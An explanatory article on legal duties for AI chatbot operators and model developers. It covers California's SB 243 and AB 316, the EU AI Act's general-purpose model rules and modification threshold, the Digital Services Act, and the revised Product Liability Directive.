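California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It puts the duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users, so a startup that runs a companion on a downloaded model can't leave those duties to the model's developer. The operator must have and publish a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, which probably covers much of what Airbnb and DoorDash do with chatbots.

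A second California law, AB 316, took effect the same day. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault, so a developer and a deployer may blame each other.

The European Union divides the duties among several laws. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Developers of open-weight models get some exemptions, unless the models are in this group.

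Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing the safeguards for a few thousand dollars would take far less computation than that. The threshold spares businesses that make small adjustments from these duties, but it is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety.

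The EU's Digital Services Act sets trust and safety rules for services that host users' content. They must act on reports of illegal material, explain their restrictions and, in most cases, accept appeals. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks. These rules clearly cover Grok's images once they are posted on X, but they apply less clearly to a private conversation with a chatbot. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, so it is large enough to fall under the strictest rules if the European Commission classes it as a search engine.

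The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognized psychological harm, and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone harmed by a hobbyist's modified model may have no company to sue.
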